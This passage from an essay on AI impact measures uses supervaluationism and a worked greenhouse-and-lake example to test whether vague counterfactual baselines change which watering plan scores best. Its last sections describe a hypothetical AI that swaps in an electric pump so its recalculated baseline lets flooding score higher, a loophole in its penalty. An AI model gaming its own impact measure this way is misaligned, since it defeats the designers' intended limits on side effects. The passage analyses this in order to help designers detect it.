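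Occasional random actions help to rule out such a model, especially if the learning system prefers simple explanations. But *Embedded Agency* warns that random exploration shows what happens when an agent takes an action unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when it takes that action routinely. For example, cooks who share a kitchen with a robot may ignore it when it randomly pauses for a minute, but not if it never moves.

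### A check by sharpenings

Some of these open questions don't matter in practice. Supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, offers a way to find those that do. It counts a vague statement as true if it is true on every admissible sharpening. A sharpening is one precise way of settling everything that the statement leaves open, and it is admissible if it fits what the words mean. Stalnaker's treatment of tied worlds works like this. The theory suggests a check for a "would have" clause, although the check is an inference and not part of any of the proposals:

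1. List the admissible sharpenings of the clause.
2. Score each candidate policy under each of them.
3. See whether the ranking changes.

Suppose an AI waters a greenhouse from a lake. It loses one point for every centimetre of difference between the lake's level at the end of the month and what the level would have been "if the AI had not been watering". Drip watering earns 20 points and lowers the lake by 4 cm, sprinklers earn 24 and lower it by 10 cm, and flooding the beds earns 27 and lowers it by 20 cm.

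The clause can be sharpened in at least three ways. The AI might be installed but idle while the farmer waits for it to start, so the lake doesn't fall. Or there might be no AI, and the farmer might run his own pump for half of each day or for the whole day. The lake would then fall by 1 or 2 cm respectively if he has only a hand pump, and by 10 or 20 cm if he has an electric one.

| Plan | AI idle | Hand pump, half days | Hand pump, full days | Electric pump, half days | Electric pump, full days |
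|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drip | 16 | 17 | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Sprinklers | 14 | 15 | 16 | 24 | 14 |
| Flooding | 7 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 27 |

On the farm with the hand pump, the relevant sharpenings are those in the first three columns. The scores differ, but drip watering comes first and flooding last in all three. The clause's vagueness is therefore harmless, and the designer can pick any of these sharpenings.

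On the farm with the electric pump, a different plan wins in the first column and in each of the last two. The same three plans still win if we penalize only lake levels below the baseline. Someone has to decide what the clause means before the AI starts. If nobody can, the designer could choose the plan whose worst score is highest, which is the sprinklers, with a worst score of 14. This choice is cautious only if the list of sharpenings is complete.

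The word "admissible" is vague too. Perhaps a neighbour would have drained the lake if the AI hadn't been there, and people might disagree about whether to count that as admissible. The designer can add the doubtful case and run the check again, and the disagreement doesn't matter if the ranking stays the same.

### Why an optimiser finds the disagreements

The check covers only the plans on the list, and an optimiser may find others. Suppose the designer of the first farm's AI chose the full-day baseline because all three sharpenings gave the same ranking. Each month, the program recalculates the baseline from the farm's current equipment. In April, the AI replaces the hand pump with an electric one. In May, the baseline therefore falls by 20 cm instead of 2, and flooding scores 27 instead of 9. The best score available with the hand pump was 18. The AI has moved from a situation where the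 sharpenings agree to one where they don't, because the full-day baseline gives it a higher score there.

A policy's score in the code is the score the designer would endorse plus a gap. The gap is zero for policies on which the sharpenings agree. If one policy in a million has a positive gap, three examples chosen by hand will almost certainly not include it, but a search through all million will find it if the gap is large enough to rank it first. Arbital describes this as pressure on the AI to look for loopholes in an imperfect impact measure, and warns that a more capable AI has more options where it might find them.

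A designer can use the same kind of search before deployment, looking for the policy whose scores vary most between sharpenings instead of the one with the highest score. With the hand pump, each plan's scores are within 2 points of each other. A search that included buying equipment would find flooding with an electric pump, which scores anywhere from 7 to 27, and the designer would know to rule out changes to the baseline's pump. This only works if the designer's search reaches the policies the agent will later consider, which becomes harder as agents become more capable.
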